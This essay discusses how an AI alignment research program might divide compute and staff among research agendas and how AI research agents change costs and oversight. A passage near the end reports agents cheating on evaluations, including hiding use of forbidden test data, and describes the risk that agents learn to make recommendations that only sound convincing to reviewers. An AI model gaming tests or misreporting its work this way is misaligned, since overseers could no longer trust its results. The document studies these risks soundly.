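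The study of stomach ulcers is the usual example of a research community settling too early. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent specialist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. For about three decades, researchers concentrated on stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. They doubt that the case shows any harm from fast communication, and think other examples of such harm may be hard to find.

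In their account, early bacterial research had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories couldn't reproduce its results. Treatments that reduced acid also seemed to work, so doctors had little reason to look for another cause. Similarly, methods that keep current AI models mostly well behaved could discourage research on deeper problems. Palmer had also used a staining technique that was unsuitable for these bacteria, which a paper he cited had already pointed out. Before closing an agenda because of one negative study, a program should ask the agenda's supporters what is wrong with the study's method.

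### People move slowly and compute moves fast

A program can reassign chips in days, at least if its agendas share a cluster and similar software. Researchers can't switch agendas so easily, and they have other job offers. Under strict halving, a researcher who joined one of the eight agendas at random would have a 50% chance of seeing it lose funding after the first round and a 75% chance by the end of the second. If each round lasted a year, many good researchers would probably prefer a steadier job at an AI company.

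The program should therefore use the halving rule mostly for compute. It could guarantee salaries for three to five years and review compute every quarter. The guaranteed salaries would also be each agenda's minimum share. This suits theoretical work particularly well, because losing compute for a quarter would hardly affect it. Losing compute would hurt interpretability research more, so its minimum also has to include enough chips for experiments on small models.

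When the program closes an agenda, it should give the staff perhaps a year's notice and pay for some of them to retrain. This is expensive, but researchers in the surviving agendas will see how it treats their colleagues, and they are more likely to report a bad result honestly if it won't put them out of work within a month.

For decades, observatories and supercomputing centers have divided scarce machine time in a similar way among scientists whose salaries come mostly from elsewhere. The US Department of Energy allocates about 60% of the time on its largest computers for open science through an annual competition called INCITE, and the computing centers' directors keep a smaller share for other uses. The director of the Hubble Space Telescope's science institute also reserves some observing time for unexpected events.

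In 2018 the European Southern Observatory tried having applicants assess one another's proposals, which takes fewer resources than using an ordinary panel. The results were statistically the same as a panel's. This shows that the new method is about as good as panels, but it doesn't show that either picks the best science. An alignment program that copied the method would have to stop applicants from marking down their rivals, for example by asking them to assess only requests from agendas that draw on a different pool of compute.

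A program should also keep some compute uncommitted. It can't know in advance which results will deserve a large follow-up experiment, and compute awarded through the next annual competition may arrive too late.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents do some of a researcher's work, but a program can reassign them as quickly as chips. This could greatly change the division between people and compute, depending on how much of the research the agents can do.

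AI agents can already do a lot when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

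Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on computer code. But when the company tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic tested only one idea in a simple way, so it may have missed an improvement. Still, a program that moved its compute because of the 0.97 score would have done so too soon.

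A later experiment covered more of the problems that alignment researchers work on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents tried one training method after another for up to 48 hours and saw how each scored on several safety tests. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

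The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

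Agents do much worse on open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents spent six days on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

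Most work in AI companies is still done by a mixture of people and AI. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

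These limits may not last long. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR pilot with a single task, randomly assigned people one of two Claude models to help them make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A program should therefore expect to redo its plans for agents at least once a year. ARIA's Safeguarded AI canceled its largest award because AI progress had overtaken the plan.

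### How cheap experiments change the split

A rough calculation shows how a budget changes when agents take over the routine work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Suppose that testing one idea takes 40 hours of work, $1,000 of computing and eight hours of an expert's time to judge the result, and that an agent needs as many hours as a person.

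| | Person does the work | Agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Work | $6,000 | $160 |
| Computing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expert judgment | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total for one idea | $8,200 | $2,360 |
| Ideas tested for $1 million | 122 | 424 |
| Hours of expert judgment needed | 976 | 3,390 |

The program can test about three and a half times as many ideas. Computing rises from 12% of the cost to 42%, so chips become scarcer relative to money. Expert judgment rises from 15% of the cost to 51%. If the program's experts can spare only 1,000 hours, they can judge 125 ideas, so the agents will save money but add almost nothing to the number of ideas tested properly.

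The first round of successive halving could also include more agendas if each trial took fewer resources. If a first trial took a quarter of a unit instead of a whole one, the same 8 units would cover 32 agendas, or several versions of each of the original eight. This would make it easier to try unusual ideas. But someone would have to compare 32 sets of early results, and a careless comparison would bring the sound agenda's chance of surviving the cut back towards 50%.

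Adding agents doesn't automatically make their ideas more varied. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents without instructions soon settled on a few similar ideas, and they made much faster progress when each started in a different direction. Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied the agents' ideas were and how well the agents did, perhaps because every agent was trying to improve the same scores. When the goal is to explore, a program should still assign its agents different directions, since doing so takes almost no effort.

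AI could also do some of the judging. Mule and colleagues see filtering machine-made ideas as a new bottleneck, and models like theirs, which predict which of two ideas is better, could shorten the list of ideas. Automatic checks can also catch some cheating. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before seeing its results and couldn't change the description afterwards. A second AI compared the description with the code. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data, but they can't know how much they missed.

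*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main danger is the errors people miss, even if AI agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work. Training rewards agents for research that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones judges overlook. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake in hundreds of papers. Someone who counts those papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that a system is safe.

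They expect people to end up like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. They also say that dividing resources between research directions is one of the hardest tasks to supervise. Human reviewers already do this poorly, and an agent trained on their approval could learn to make recommendations that sound convincing to them. Agents could still run the calculations behind an allocation, but their recommendations shouldn't decide it.

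A program is more likely to notice such errors if it repeats important results with a model from a different company and keeps some tests hidden from every agent. It should also pay people specifically to judge results. If it buys agents before it finds these judges, it will have results that nobody has time to read.

Agents should also change what human researchers do. Agents are most useful where success is easy to check, as with a safety score or a mathematical proof, and least useful where the hard part is deciding what to measure. Once agents are doing much of the measurable work, another person adds little to it, so the program should move people towards questions that agents can't yet handle. In learning theory, for example, an agent might prove a theorem while a person decides whether it applies to real models. This makes a stable staff more important, because people who can make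 such judgments take years to train.
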